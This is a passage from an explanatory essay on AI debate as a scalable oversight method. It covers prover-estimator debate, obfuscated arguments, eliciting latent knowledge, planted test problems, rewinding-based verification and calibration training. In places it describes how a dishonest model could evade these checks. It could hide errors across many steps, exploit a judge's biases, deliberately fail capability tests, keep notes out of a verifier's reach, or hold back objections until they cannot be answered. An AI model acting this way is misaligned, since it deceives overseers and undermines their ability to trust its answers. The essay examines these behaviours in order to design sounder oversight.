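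where η is a margin of error that gets smaller as Bob does more work. Soundness doesn't require stability, or an Alice who can answer her own subclaims. If people are wrong about which arguments are stable, honest answers may go unrewarded, but Bob can still defeat false ones.

The difference between honesty and lying is therefore about 1/n, compared with about 1/n^c in recursive debate if Bob picked branches at random. For n = 1,000 and c = 3, trainers could expect to see the effect of a lie after about a thousand debates instead of a billion.

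Bob pays for this with extra work. The 2025 theorem gives him a number of steps proportional to

q × 2^(2q) × n × d² / η²

where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim, and each step may consult Alice. Two features of this formula limit what "comparable" effort means. First, η has to be smaller than 1/n, or it would hide the reward for honesty. Bob's work then grows at least as fast as n³, so he saves effort over checking the whole proof only if c is greater than 3.

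Second, the theorem requires q to be about c × (8/ε)^c. With ε = 0.1 and c = 4, that is roughly 160 million subclaims per round, ignoring constant factors, and 2^(2q) has nearly 100 million digits. This is still a constant in the theory, because q doesn't depend on n. A trained Bob doesn't need to list every combination of answers, and for many arguments a few estimates like "about 90 per cent each" would be enough. But the proof covers only a Bob who lists them all, so evidence that a trained Bob can keep up with Alice has to come from experiments.

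### An equilibrium with Alice in the lead

Soundness guarantees a suitable Bob for each Alice, but not a single Bob who can handle every Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Alice leads, choosing the strategy that gives her the highest payoff when Bob responds as well as he can.

Under the second theorem, Alice answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium, if the honest argument is provable and stable often enough. That bound is only 60 per cent when ε = 0.1, and 96 per cent when ε = 0.01. The players may fall short of their best responses by less than ε/(2n), a very small margin when the last round is worth 1 point.

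Training would have to make Bob adapt quickly when Alice changes her strategy. In the argument with ten subclaims, Bob has learned to say about 90 per cent for each because the flaw could be anywhere. If Alice starts putting the flaw in the first subclaim every time, she can say that his 90 per cent for it is too high and gain 0.9 of the stake. She profits until Bob has learned her new habit. Trainers could at least notice some failures, because Alice will earn less than a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments she can defend.

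The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may answer some of them wrongly. Bob's estimates may be badly off on a particular question as long as Alice can't predict which one.

### A Bob who gives no estimates

In October 2026, Li and three colleagues, who had all worked on the revision, published a protocol that handles the same stable problems and avoids these two weaknesses. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights he calculates from the structure of the argument.

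The weights are chosen so that any set of subclaims whose answers, if reversed, would overturn Alice's conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The weights sum to ρ. If her conclusion is false and her answers support it, correcting her wrong answers would overturn it, so the subclaims she answered wrongly have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the chance that he reaches a leaf on which Alice is wrong is at least 1/ρ^d.

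With ρ = 4 and five rounds, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times would raise that probability to 99 per cent. If Alice splits each claim into 99 subclaims, the whole tree has about 9.5 billion leaves. Li and colleagues prove that the number of checks must grow like ρ^d under any protocol in which the only information about how the human judge decides comes from asking the judge questions.

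Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does, and Bob's method works against any false answer without adapting to Alice's strategy. This guarantee applies to each question separately. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, and doesn't have to know or report whether any subclaim is true.

### The honesty that these protocols need

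The argument from obfuscation to ELK assumed that the judge depends on the debaters to report their beliefs truthfully. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can conceal a belief at no cost, provided Alice can't exploit the false estimate. Suppose he has somehow learned that the smaller factor of RSA-2048 lies below X, which makes the first subclaim false, but he still gives it 50 per cent. The table shows what he loses in the final round, on average, compared with stating 0, if the final stake is 1 point:

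| Does Alice know where the factor is? | Loss under a logarithmic score | Loss in prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Yes | 0.69 nats | 0.5 points |

The scoring rule penalises him in both cases, whereas in the debate he loses only if Alice can predict the direction of his error. Bob therefore needs estimates whose errors she can't predict, and these don't have to be his credences. The construction in the soundness proof uses only Alice's behaviour and the correct answers, not his beliefs.

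The case in the second row of the table also threatens the protocol. A reader of the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. If neither knew, her lie would earn nothing, but because she knows, she can say that his 50 per cent estimate is too high and collect half the stake. Doing so reveals the flaw in her own argument, but apart from the opening bonus, her rewards don't depend on whether her first answer survives.

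Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to navigate arguments he can't defend against. Irving thinks the result needs some "B knows what A knows" condition, which trainers might meet by letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context and keeping the two models similar. This condition also concerns what a model knows, so it brings back part of the ELK problem. But it is much weaker, because Bob needs access to Alice's knowledge only to make estimates, and nobody has to find out whether he describes that knowledge truthfully.

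The game does draw out some of what Alice knows. An honest Alice earns more than a lying one if she can support her answer with a stable argument and answer each of its subclaims, so training should lead her to give answers she can support this way. A lying Alice who spots an error in Bob's estimates also has a reason to reveal it. Knowledge that would help neither debater stays hidden, as does anything the model can't turn into subclaims it can answer, such as the meaning of the foreign word in the translation example.

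Barnes made a similar point in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She imagined a more ambitious protocol that could recognise when debaters would know where an argument was flawed, even if the argument was long and unstable. She wrote that this still "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because a model may know things for which it has no argument that people can understand.

As with a scoring rule, if the judge makes predictable mistakes about the leaves, Bob does best by predicting them. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if judges tended to believe claims with a positive tone and doubt negative ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the judge's opinions contradict one another. If Bob predicted those opinions, his estimates would be inconsistent. If he stayed consistent, the judge would disagree with him in the last round. Alice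 could benefit in either case. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem. He treats debate as a fast way to evaluate a very large tree of human judgements, so it doesn't help if biased judgements would make the full tree give an unsafe answer.

The protocol nevertheless shows that debate can be sound against obfuscated arguments without the debaters truthfully reporting their beliefs. When Alice's lie contains a flaw that nobody can find, Bob can answer by giving uncertain estimates for the right subclaims, and the judge never has to ask either debater what they think of the conclusion. However, Alice also loses with a true answer if all her arguments for it are unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

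## True answers that the weaker honesty leaves out

Prover-estimator debate leaves out true answers that Alice can support only with unstable arguments. Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that favours the correct answer whenever a model can efficiently find it. A protocol that avoids rewarding lies achieves only half of this.

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a requirement for usefulness but not for safety. Leaving out true answers that Alice can't defend still matters for training, because training gives her almost no reason to prefer them to falsehoods.

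### A thousand steps that must all hold

Suppose Alice has a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and her conclusion follows only if every step is right. Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 100. If he treats his doubts as independent, the probability of the conclusion is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

Bob has misjudged each step by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the conclusion has dropped from certain to unlikely. He can lower it further by claiming that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then still gives each step 99.9 per cent but gives the conclusion zero. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument with one hidden error.

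The scores are also nearly the same. Suppose Alice splits her claim once and the trainers have set ρ, the measure of how sensitive an argument may be, to 4. She gets 1 point if the opening draw matches her answer and up to 16 points from the judge's ruling on the final step. Bob opens with a probability of zero, so she misses the first point. She then picks a step and says that 99.9 per cent is too low a probability for it. The judge finds the step correct, and she earns 16 × 0.001 = 0.016 points.

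If Alice's argument had one hidden error, she would also earn 0.016 points in 999 debates out of 1,000. In the remaining debate she would lose nearly 16 points, which brings her average to zero. Trainers would need thousands of debates to notice the difference, and they could check all 1,000 steps with less effort.

Trainers could instead set ρ higher. An argument with q subclaims has a ρ of at most q, which it reaches when all the subclaims must hold, so setting ρ to q would exclude none of these arguments. But in the corrected theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake, where d is the number of splits. If she splits her argument into ten subclaims three times, with ρ set to 10, that is one ten-thousandth. Bob's margin of error must be smaller still, and the work the theorem allows him grows with the inverse square of that margin,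 here by a factor of at least 100 million. Rewarding unstable honest arguments therefore takes a lot of work, and beyond some point it takes less work to read the whole argument.

### Arguments that survive an error

Now suppose that Alice supports a claim with five independent pieces of evidence, each 90 per cent likely to be right, and that the claim stands if at least three are. The chance of that is

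0.9^5 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.991

A claim can be more certain than any single piece of evidence for it. In the software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice cites many tests as evidence that her program works. Bob may doubt whether any single test proves much, but together the tests can still make her claim likely.

The 2025 version of their paper used votes like this to make unstable arguments stable. The method goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. For each step at the bottom of the argument, Alice gives several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. She combines the results into a larger claim, repeats this several times with fresh evidence, and takes a vote on that claim too. She continues up to the main conclusion.

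If each vote has five members and Alice groups her 1,000 steps in tens, the method gives these figures:

| Part of the argument | Chance that one version is right | Chance after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 90 per cent | 99.1 per cent |
| Ten steps | 91.8 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| 100 steps | 95.2 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| All 1,000 steps | 99.0 per cent | No further vote |

Without the votes, a conclusion that depends on 1,000 steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, would have practically no chance of being right. The votes require 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 independent pieces of evidence for every step. Some scientific claims may have that much support, but a step in a derivation often has only one justification.

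The pieces must also be independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this "must be established via other means" because the protocol doesn't check it. If all five rely on the same faulty measurement, they may all be wrong together 10 per cent of the time, which makes the vote wrong 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.9 per cent. A false claim can then pass, so anyone who uses votes to get stability needs independence for safety as well as usefulness.

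*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author had not had a specialist check it, works through this case. A judge who examines the pieces one by one sees the same 10 per cent error rate whether or not they share a flaw. By the standard formula for the variance of an average, a correlation of even 0.01 between errors makes any number of pieces worth at most about 100 independent ones. The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but a patient prover could behave well until people trusted its evidence.

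The 2026 revision of the protocol no longer contains the voting theorem, and votes get much less credit under its corrected definition of stability. Bob's estimates now need to be accurate only for each piece individually, so he may claim that the errors are correlated. Even if all five pieces are right, he can give each a 90 per cent chance of being right, claim that errors always occur three at a time, and so put the chance of a wrong vote at one in six.

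If Alice's conclusion needs ten such votes to go her way, Bob can claim that exactly three of the 50 pieces are wrong and that all three belong to the same vote. Each piece then gets a probability of 94 per cent and the conclusion gets zero. Without any votes, he would have had to lower each of the ten steps to 90 per cent to bring the conclusion to zero. Adding evidence for each step therefore doesn't protect a chain of steps under the corrected definition. The conclusion itself has to tolerate errors, as it does when two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works.

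### Barnes, Pfau and Irving on completeness

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed with her comment.

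Pfau asked Barnes to explain. He could see why the result didn't surprise her if she had always known that obfuscated arguments threatened only completeness, but he expected it to significantly change the views of most people who had heard of the problem. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and nothing in it ruled out that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that looked suspicious. She added that the new protocol did not solve the examples in that post.

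The examples support her claim. Bob's proof that a primality test works is useless if one lemma fails, and the honest arguments about physics had dozens of nodes where a single error could undermine the answer. An opponent who spread small doubts over all of those nodes would still defeat the honest debater under the new rules. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short or robust enough that a random search would find its flaws. Stable arguments are close to what they meant by robust ones.

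Pfau's point also holds, because in 2020 nobody had shown that an honest debater could defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the error. A developer who worried that debate would train models to produce convincing falsehoods learns something from the theorem, but one who wanted true answers from a model learns mainly which answers to expect.

How many true answers the weaker honesty leaves out depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes suggested that she and the other debaters in her physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought her general recipe for obfuscating any claim might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. But she considered it easy to find things that a model knows but has no compact argument for, such as how to translate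 a language it learned without parallel texts, though she allowed that such cases might be rare.

Pfau proposed measuring this with questions like "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater may present a different, correct proof, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about what a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like. He wanted such questions because they resemble requests for research advice, where people might most want an AI system's judgement.

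Another reader, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes replied that the original definition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. She thought stability had to be weighed against compactness (how much argument there is to explore). In her view, the key question is how quickly a judge gathers evidence about which debater is lying.

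Irving added a third requirement, that Alice can correctly answer the subclaims of her own argument. Without it, the other two could be satisfied by a multilinear extension, which re-encodes a proof as a much larger table so that changing one entry in the original changes a large share of the new entries. The argument would then have plenty of redundant evidence. But computing a single new entry may require the entire original proof, so Alice may have no way to answer the claims she is defending.

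### When one debater knows more

The protocol also needs Irving's condition that Bob knows what Alice knows. A mismatch is a problem only when Alice is stronger, because the theorem guarantees that an honest Alice with a stable argument gets her reward even if Bob is stronger. Developers would face this problem if they used an older model as the estimator because they understand it better.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite this assumption as a reason to remove the second debater. They use interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weak verifier, who should accept true claims and nearly always reject false ones. Earlier methods of this kind fail when the computation relies on something that no formula describes, such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues' main protocols handle such a computation if it is robust, meaning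 that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers it receives is wrong.

In outline, Alice works through the entire computation and records every question for the human judge along with its answer. She sends a checksum, a short value computed from the record, so that she can't freely change the record later. She then proves that her conclusion follows from the recorded answers, and the verifier has the judge check a random sample of them. If the conclusion is false and the computation is robust, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. If ε is 1 per cent, 300 checks would find at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time, whether the record held ten thousand answers or ten million.

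This means Bob no longer has to match Alice. But she now has to carry out the full computation, whereas a recursive debate expands only the disputed part. People must also express the argument as a formal computation, which would be hard for an informal argument about physics.

Robustness excludes much the same true answers as stability does, so removing Bob doesn't help Alice when her argument is unstable. In the argument with 1,000 essential steps, one wrong answer can change the result, and the verifier would need about 950 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof of this kind works for all computations. If the result depends on every answer and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all.

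### Judges who share a mistake

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when people supply the answers, since people make mistakes anyway. They suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well if the mistakes are random. But if 80 per cent of people get a question wrong for the same reason, the majority answer from five people will be wrong 94 per cent of the time.

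Shared mistakes like this are a problem for any debate that, as Irving puts it, only speeds up the evaluation of a tree of human judgements. He thinks some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but prover-estimator debate is not guaranteed to.

His example is the use of AI systems to do safety research, which several organisations plan to supervise with methods like debate. People like to believe that new safety schemes will work. If Alice truthfully argues that a scheme will fail on more capable models, she may reach a correct but unwelcome leaf and lose because the judge rejects it. Bob will be rewarded if he predicts the judge's optimism. Alice can therefore lose with a true answer and a stable argument, even when the model knows that the judge is mistaken.

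### How much of the ELK argument remains

Since debate can be sound without truthful reports of belief, what remains of the ELK argument concerns true answers, and it applies with different force to different kinds:

| True answer | Why debate fails to reward it | What could help without solving ELK |
|---|---|---|
| One whose argument needs every step | Small doubts about the steps overturn the conclusion | Formal proofs, or evidence that the debaters would have found a flaw |
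| One the model learned from patterns in data | There is no argument that people can follow | Putting the patterns into a form people can use |
| One that depends on leaves people misjudge | The judge rules against the truth | Better judges, or protocols that tolerate the bias |

Mathematics is the easiest case in the first row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and keep debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. But many questions don't divide neatly into the exact and the empirical. For example, an argument that a large program has no security hole depends on every part of the program and on how people will use it, which no one can fully formalise.

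For arguments of that sort, it would be enough to know that the debaters could have found a flaw. The ELK argument remains strongest in the second row. A model that can translate a sentence but can't justify the translation can offer only its belief, and rearranging the debate won't supply the missing argument. In the third row, the judge is like the SmartVault's owners, who see a diamond on the video after it is gone.

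The weaker honesty is more likely to leave out a true reassurance than a true warning. A debater that knows which step of a plan is dangerous can point to it, and the judge then has one claim to examine. But the claim that no step is dangerous depends on every step. So debate without ELK can more easily give people grounds to reject a bad plan than to approve a good one.

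## Testing whether a debater could have found the flaw

If the debaters would have found any mistake in a long argument where every step matters, a judge could safely accept it. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise such arguments. It would test what the debaters can do, so the judge wouldn't have to trust what they say they believe.

### Arguments that follow the debaters' own thinking

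Barnes distinguishes arguments that follow the debaters' own understanding of the subject, where they could easily tell which branch contained a flaw, from arguments that divide the subject in a way that gives them no such help. A proof that a primality test is correct fails if any lemma is false, just as Alice's claim that RSA-2048 is prime fails if any range contains a factor. The debaters know enough mathematics to judge a proposed lemma quickly, but they have no knowledge that would help them decide which range to suspect.

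Suppose a false argument has 1,024 leaves, only one of them false, and Bob picks the right half 99 per cent of the time in each of ten rounds. He reaches the false leaf in about 90 per cent of debates. A judge who starts out 50 per cent confident that the argument is unsound, and then sees Bob end at a true leaf, should lower that to about 9 per cent. Checking ten random leaves and finding them all true would lower it only to 49.8 per cent. With a million leaves, Bob needs twenty rounds and still finds the flaw about 82 per cent of the time.

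All of this depends on the judge knowing that Bob is right 99 per cent of the time. Otherwise a failed search may only mean that he was guessing.

### Debating the structure of an argument

A reader of the 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether anyone could find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Their rules already allowed this. Each round included an extra question about which answer was better given all the claims in that round, so that a debater could attack a misleading impression as well as a false statement. Bob could use that question to argue that Alice had chosen X so that neither of them could tell whether the factor was above or below it.

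This might work for factoring, where the trick is easy to explain. The reply to the reader was that an obfuscated argument doesn't have to fool an expert, as long as the expert can't explain its flaw to the judge. For example, a physicist may feel that an approach makes things messy but have only long experience to support that feeling.

Human debating contests suggest that judges may reward such claims anyway. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, recommends borrowing rules from these contests. In the comments, David Africa, a former champion debater, recalled that competitors misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward them. He said he had seen something similar in a few of his own AI debate experiments. This is anecdotal, but it fits the worry that a judge who can't assess an argument's structure will respond to how the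 criticism sounds.

A judge can check some objections to an argument's structure without expertise. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the judge can check Bob's objection that a conclusion is too sensitive to errors by solving a linear program whose only inputs are Alice's answers and the rule that combines them.

But sensitivity is different from the property Barnes had in mind. A ten-lemma proof has a sensitivity of 10, so Alice would lose if she used it under a limit of 4, even if both debaters would spot a bad lemma immediately. To accept that proof, the judge needs evidence that the debaters could spot a bad lemma.

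### What the debaters know and what the judge knows

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes a way to collect this evidence. It builds on the method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, in which Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks it. The judge's work stays the same however long the argument is, and an honest debater does only slightly more work than the argument itself takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this method avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. However, Alice must then write the whole argument in steps that people can judge.

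A version that people could follow may be impossibly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that has compressed its training data into quick rules of thumb. The model answers in t steps, but an argument people could follow might take t^100. If the model took ten steps, that argument would take 10^100.

The post therefore adds a second oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. The first oracle, H, stands for human judgement, and the second, D, for the debaters' own heuristics. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. The post assumes that people could follow any answer from D if someone expanded it into enough steps.

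Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each step uses one answer from D, and expanding an answer takes another 1,000 steps. The fully expanded argument, which people could judge, has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the first 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total.

The saving disappears if D's real answer to each of the 1,000 questions is "I don't know". Alice can write "yes" or "no" beside each one and be wrong about exactly one. Bob doesn't know which one, so he needs all 1,000 expanded, which brings the total back to about a million steps.

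In this model, Alice lies about the world, for instance by claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of her ranges. She also lies about herself, by claiming that she can answer the questions in her argument with her heuristics. Bob can't show where the first lie is, but he may be able to expose the second.

### A problem with a planted answer

Bob does this by making up a similar problem whose answer he knows. The post calls this a trapdoor instance. He gives it to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy says "I don't know", Bob has to go back and dispute a step of the original argument. If it says "yes" or "no", he may continue the debate on the trapdoor instance, and he will win if the answer is wrong.

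For the debate about RSA-2048, Bob picks two large primes at random and multiplies them. He then asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain range, the kind of question Alice claimed she could answer. With small numbers, he might multiply 101 by 113 to get 11,413 and ask whether it has a factor between 80 and 106. If the copy says "no", he reveals the two primes, and the judge can check them with one multiplication.

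Bob can vary the ranges so that half of them contain a factor. A copy that guesses would then answer twenty such questions correctly about once in a million attempts. If the numbers were small enough for the model to factor, the copy would be right every time and Bob would gain nothing.

Planted problems could also provide the evidence that Bob's search is reliable. A debater that solves at most 99 per cent of them has less than a 5 per cent chance of solving 300 in a row. Since the two debaters share the same heuristics, if a copy of Alice passes this test, that is evidence that Bob could have found the flaw too.

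According to the post, the method works only if Bob can create problems of the relevant kind together with their solutions, even when D couldn't solve them. Alice must also be unable to tell these problems apart from the ones that come up in real debates.

### Answering "I don't know"

A reader of the post asked why the copy couldn't just answer "I don't know", and under the current rules it can. Alice could learn to answer confidently in a written argument but say she doesn't know when someone asks her a question on its own. Bob would then have to go back to guessing which step is wrong.

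The judge could punish that answer, but this would also hurt some honest debaters. Suppose Alice learned the factors of one number by reading them in a document. She can correctly say which ranges contain them, but her fresh copy can't factor the number that Bob has just made up. The copy truthfully says "I don't know", and Alice loses the debate even though she was right.

The researchers replied to the reader that the method would need an argument linking the difficulty of the two problems. Repeated answers of "I don't know" to similar problems would then count as evidence that Alice can't answer this one. The researchers didn't know how to define "similar" usefully. They mentioned having a different protocol with better properties, presumably prover-estimator debate.

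The copy can also avoid being caught if it recognises the planted problem. If Bob always chose primes that were too close together, Alice might notice the pattern, say "I don't know" to his numbers, and still make confident claims about RSA-2048. Bob therefore has to pick his primes exactly as the primes of RSA-2048 were picked.

### Problems that Bob can't plant

In some problems, creating a solved example is as hard as solving one. The post illustrates this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string that looks random. In a proof-of-work puzzle, Bob receives a random string x and must find a second string w so that the two together hash to a fixed target, such as all zeros. No known method beats trying one string after another. If the hash is 128 binary digits long, Bob would need about 3.4 × 10^38 attempts on average to create one solved example.

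The difficulty disappears if the target can be any string, because Bob can then pick x and w at random, compute their hash, and announce the result as the target. He knows a solution, but someone who doesn't know w can't distinguish his puzzle from one with a random target.

The post suggests that planting works when the person making the problem is free to adjust part of it:

| Problem | How Bob could plant an answer | Does it work? |
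|---|---|---|
| Find the factors of a number | Multiply two primes of his own | Yes |
| Find an input that gives a stated hash | Choose the input first and state its hash | Yes |
| Find an input that gives a fixed hash | Search for one by trial and error | No |
| Find a large group in a network whose members are all connected | Add the missing connections to a group he chose | Yes |

The researchers tried to extend this to every problem whose solutions a program can check. Suppose Bob invents a problem and a candidate solution at random. If the program accepts the candidate, he has a planted answer. If the program rejects it, he reverses the question so that a solution is anything the original program rejects, and the candidate becomes the planted answer. For his problems to resemble those in real debates, though, real debates must contain reversed questions about as often as ordinary ones.

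A route-finding example shows why this is too much to ask. Suppose the question is whether a route of at most 30 kilometres connects two towns, which navigation software can easily answer. Bob draws a random map and a random route, which turns out to be 40 kilometres long. He then reverses the question and asks Alice for a route longer than 30 kilometres that visits no town twice. He already has one, but finding such a route is NP-hard in general, meaning that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. Alice would have to answer questions that no debater with limited computing power can be expected to answer, just because she is good at finding short routes.

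The post doesn't settle which arguments planted problems could cover. It expresses the hope that the mix of problems in a model's training data might have some structure that a protocol could use.

### Giving one side more time

A reply in the discussion of the post proposed another test, for milder cases of obfuscation. These are probably common, occurring for instance whenever someone asks for the best of something. Alice names the best flight connection she found in an hour, knowing that a longer search might turn up a better one. For most such questions, the judge could give Bob two hours and see whether the answer depends on which debater has more time.

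Extra time hardly helps with factoring. If Bob tried possible factors one by one, doubling his time would let him cover factors just one binary digit longer, and the smaller factor of RSA-2048 has about a thousand binary digits. He would see no progress until he suddenly succeeded. According to the reply, one would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with extra structure that Bob can exploit, as he does when he multiplies primes he chose himself. The proof-of-work puzzle is discouraging because it has the same kind of gap, but Bob can't plant solutions to it.

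The reader who prompted this reply was more hopeful. To hide an error, Alice has to spread the doubt over many leaves. In many subjects this may be hard in a way that people could recognise. The reader suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing, to see whether something prevents it. Even when a model has learned a language without translated texts, a false translation might soon lead to contradictions. Nobody in the discussion had tested either idea.

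### How much of ELK the test needs

If the judge asks Alice whether she believes that RSA-2048 is prime, the judge can't check her answer. But Bob can ask a copy of her about a number he made himself, because he already knows the answer. A copy that can't factor the number can't pretend for long that it can. In this respect the test avoids ELK, because it rewards correct answers and nobody has to find out what Alice believes.

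Hiding an ability is easier than faking one. A dishonest Bob attacking a sound argument wants the judge to think nobody could have searched it for flaws, so he has a reason to fail any test he takes. Alice has a reason to pass, because she wants the judge to trust her argument. It therefore makes sense to test Alice's copy, although her result is evidence about Bob only if he knows what she knows.

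It is harder to get from the planted problems to the real argument. People who train a reporter for the SmartVault face a similar problem, because they know the right answers only for scenes they understand. For factoring, Bob can mostly solve this by making numbers that look exactly like the real ones. In physics, he might change one step in an accepted derivation and ask the copy to find the change. But a debater that finds 95 per cent of such changes might still miss an error written by someone who has practised hiding errors.

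If nobody can show that the planted and real problems are alike, the judge has to rely on Alice's statement that she could have found a flaw in this argument. Getting an honest statement from her is a small part of ELK, because it concerns one ability of the model, which people can partly test, rather than the many facts the model may know about the world.

### Saved copies and rules from human debate

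Later work has improved the fresh copy more than the planted problem. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on saving and restoring an AI model's state. Alice works through a computation and keeps a long record of it. The verifier then asks for one entry, restores her to the moment before the question, and asks for another. Since she doesn't remember the earlier questions, she can't adapt her answers to them.

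Guan and colleagues tried this on computations that make up to about 67 million calls to an image classifier like the one in the 2018 digit experiment. The verifier made about 76 calls and had roughly a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. The method doesn't need an honest opponent, but it works only for robust computations, which excludes arguments that need every step. It also fails if Alice can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. Bob's test would have the same weakness, because a copy that could read notes about the debate would know which number was the real one.

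The May 2026 post borrows rules from American school and college debating that address a different weakness. In some AI debates, the critic learned to save its best objection for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. In policy debate, speakers may not raise new arguments in their closing speeches, and opponents question each other after each opening speech. Such rules would give Bob a reason to state a flaw as soon as he found it, but they wouldn't show whether he could have found one.

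Researchers who work on AI debate doubted that these rules would carry over. Human debaters present their whole case at the start, which AI debaters can't do when the argument is too long to write out. Extra roles could also make self-play harder to analyse. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists a related open question, which is whether a protocol could bring back the counterarguments and cross-examination that prover-estimator debate gave up and still avoid obfuscated arguments.

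Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of their kind can do much better, but their proof lets Alice use any strategy, however much computation it takes, so it doesn't rule out such a test. They ask whether Bob could do better by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by exploiting the limits on her computing power. A planted problem exploits those limits, since Bob catches Alice only because she can't factor the number he made.

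## What experiments show about training and reading credences

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't exploit, and the theorems don't establish that training will produce one. Three kinds of experiments bear on this. Some test whether rewards make a model's stated probabilities accurate on questions with known answers. Others test whether that accuracy carries over to unfamiliar questions, the closest testable substitute for claims that nobody can settle. In the third kind, researchers look inside models for beliefs that differ from what the models state.

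### Rewarding accurate confidence

Because ordinary training on right and wrong answers encourages guessing, the team behind *Beyond Binary Rewards* changed the reward for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model gave an answer and a confidence q, and earned

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its real chance of being right.

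The logarithmic score doesn't work here. If the model gave an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier score is safer when the model chooses which answer it is scored on.

The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They then tried it on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. In the table, calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and how often the model was right:

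| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 per cent | 53 | 53.3 per cent | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0 per cent | 37 | 53.9 per cent | 46 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1 per cent | 3 | 56.2 per cent | 21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several scores as rewards on 965 forecasting questions that the models hadn't trained on. Every reward-trained model had a better Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original model. Training with the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error, while training with the Brier score gave the best separation between events that happened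 and events that didn't.

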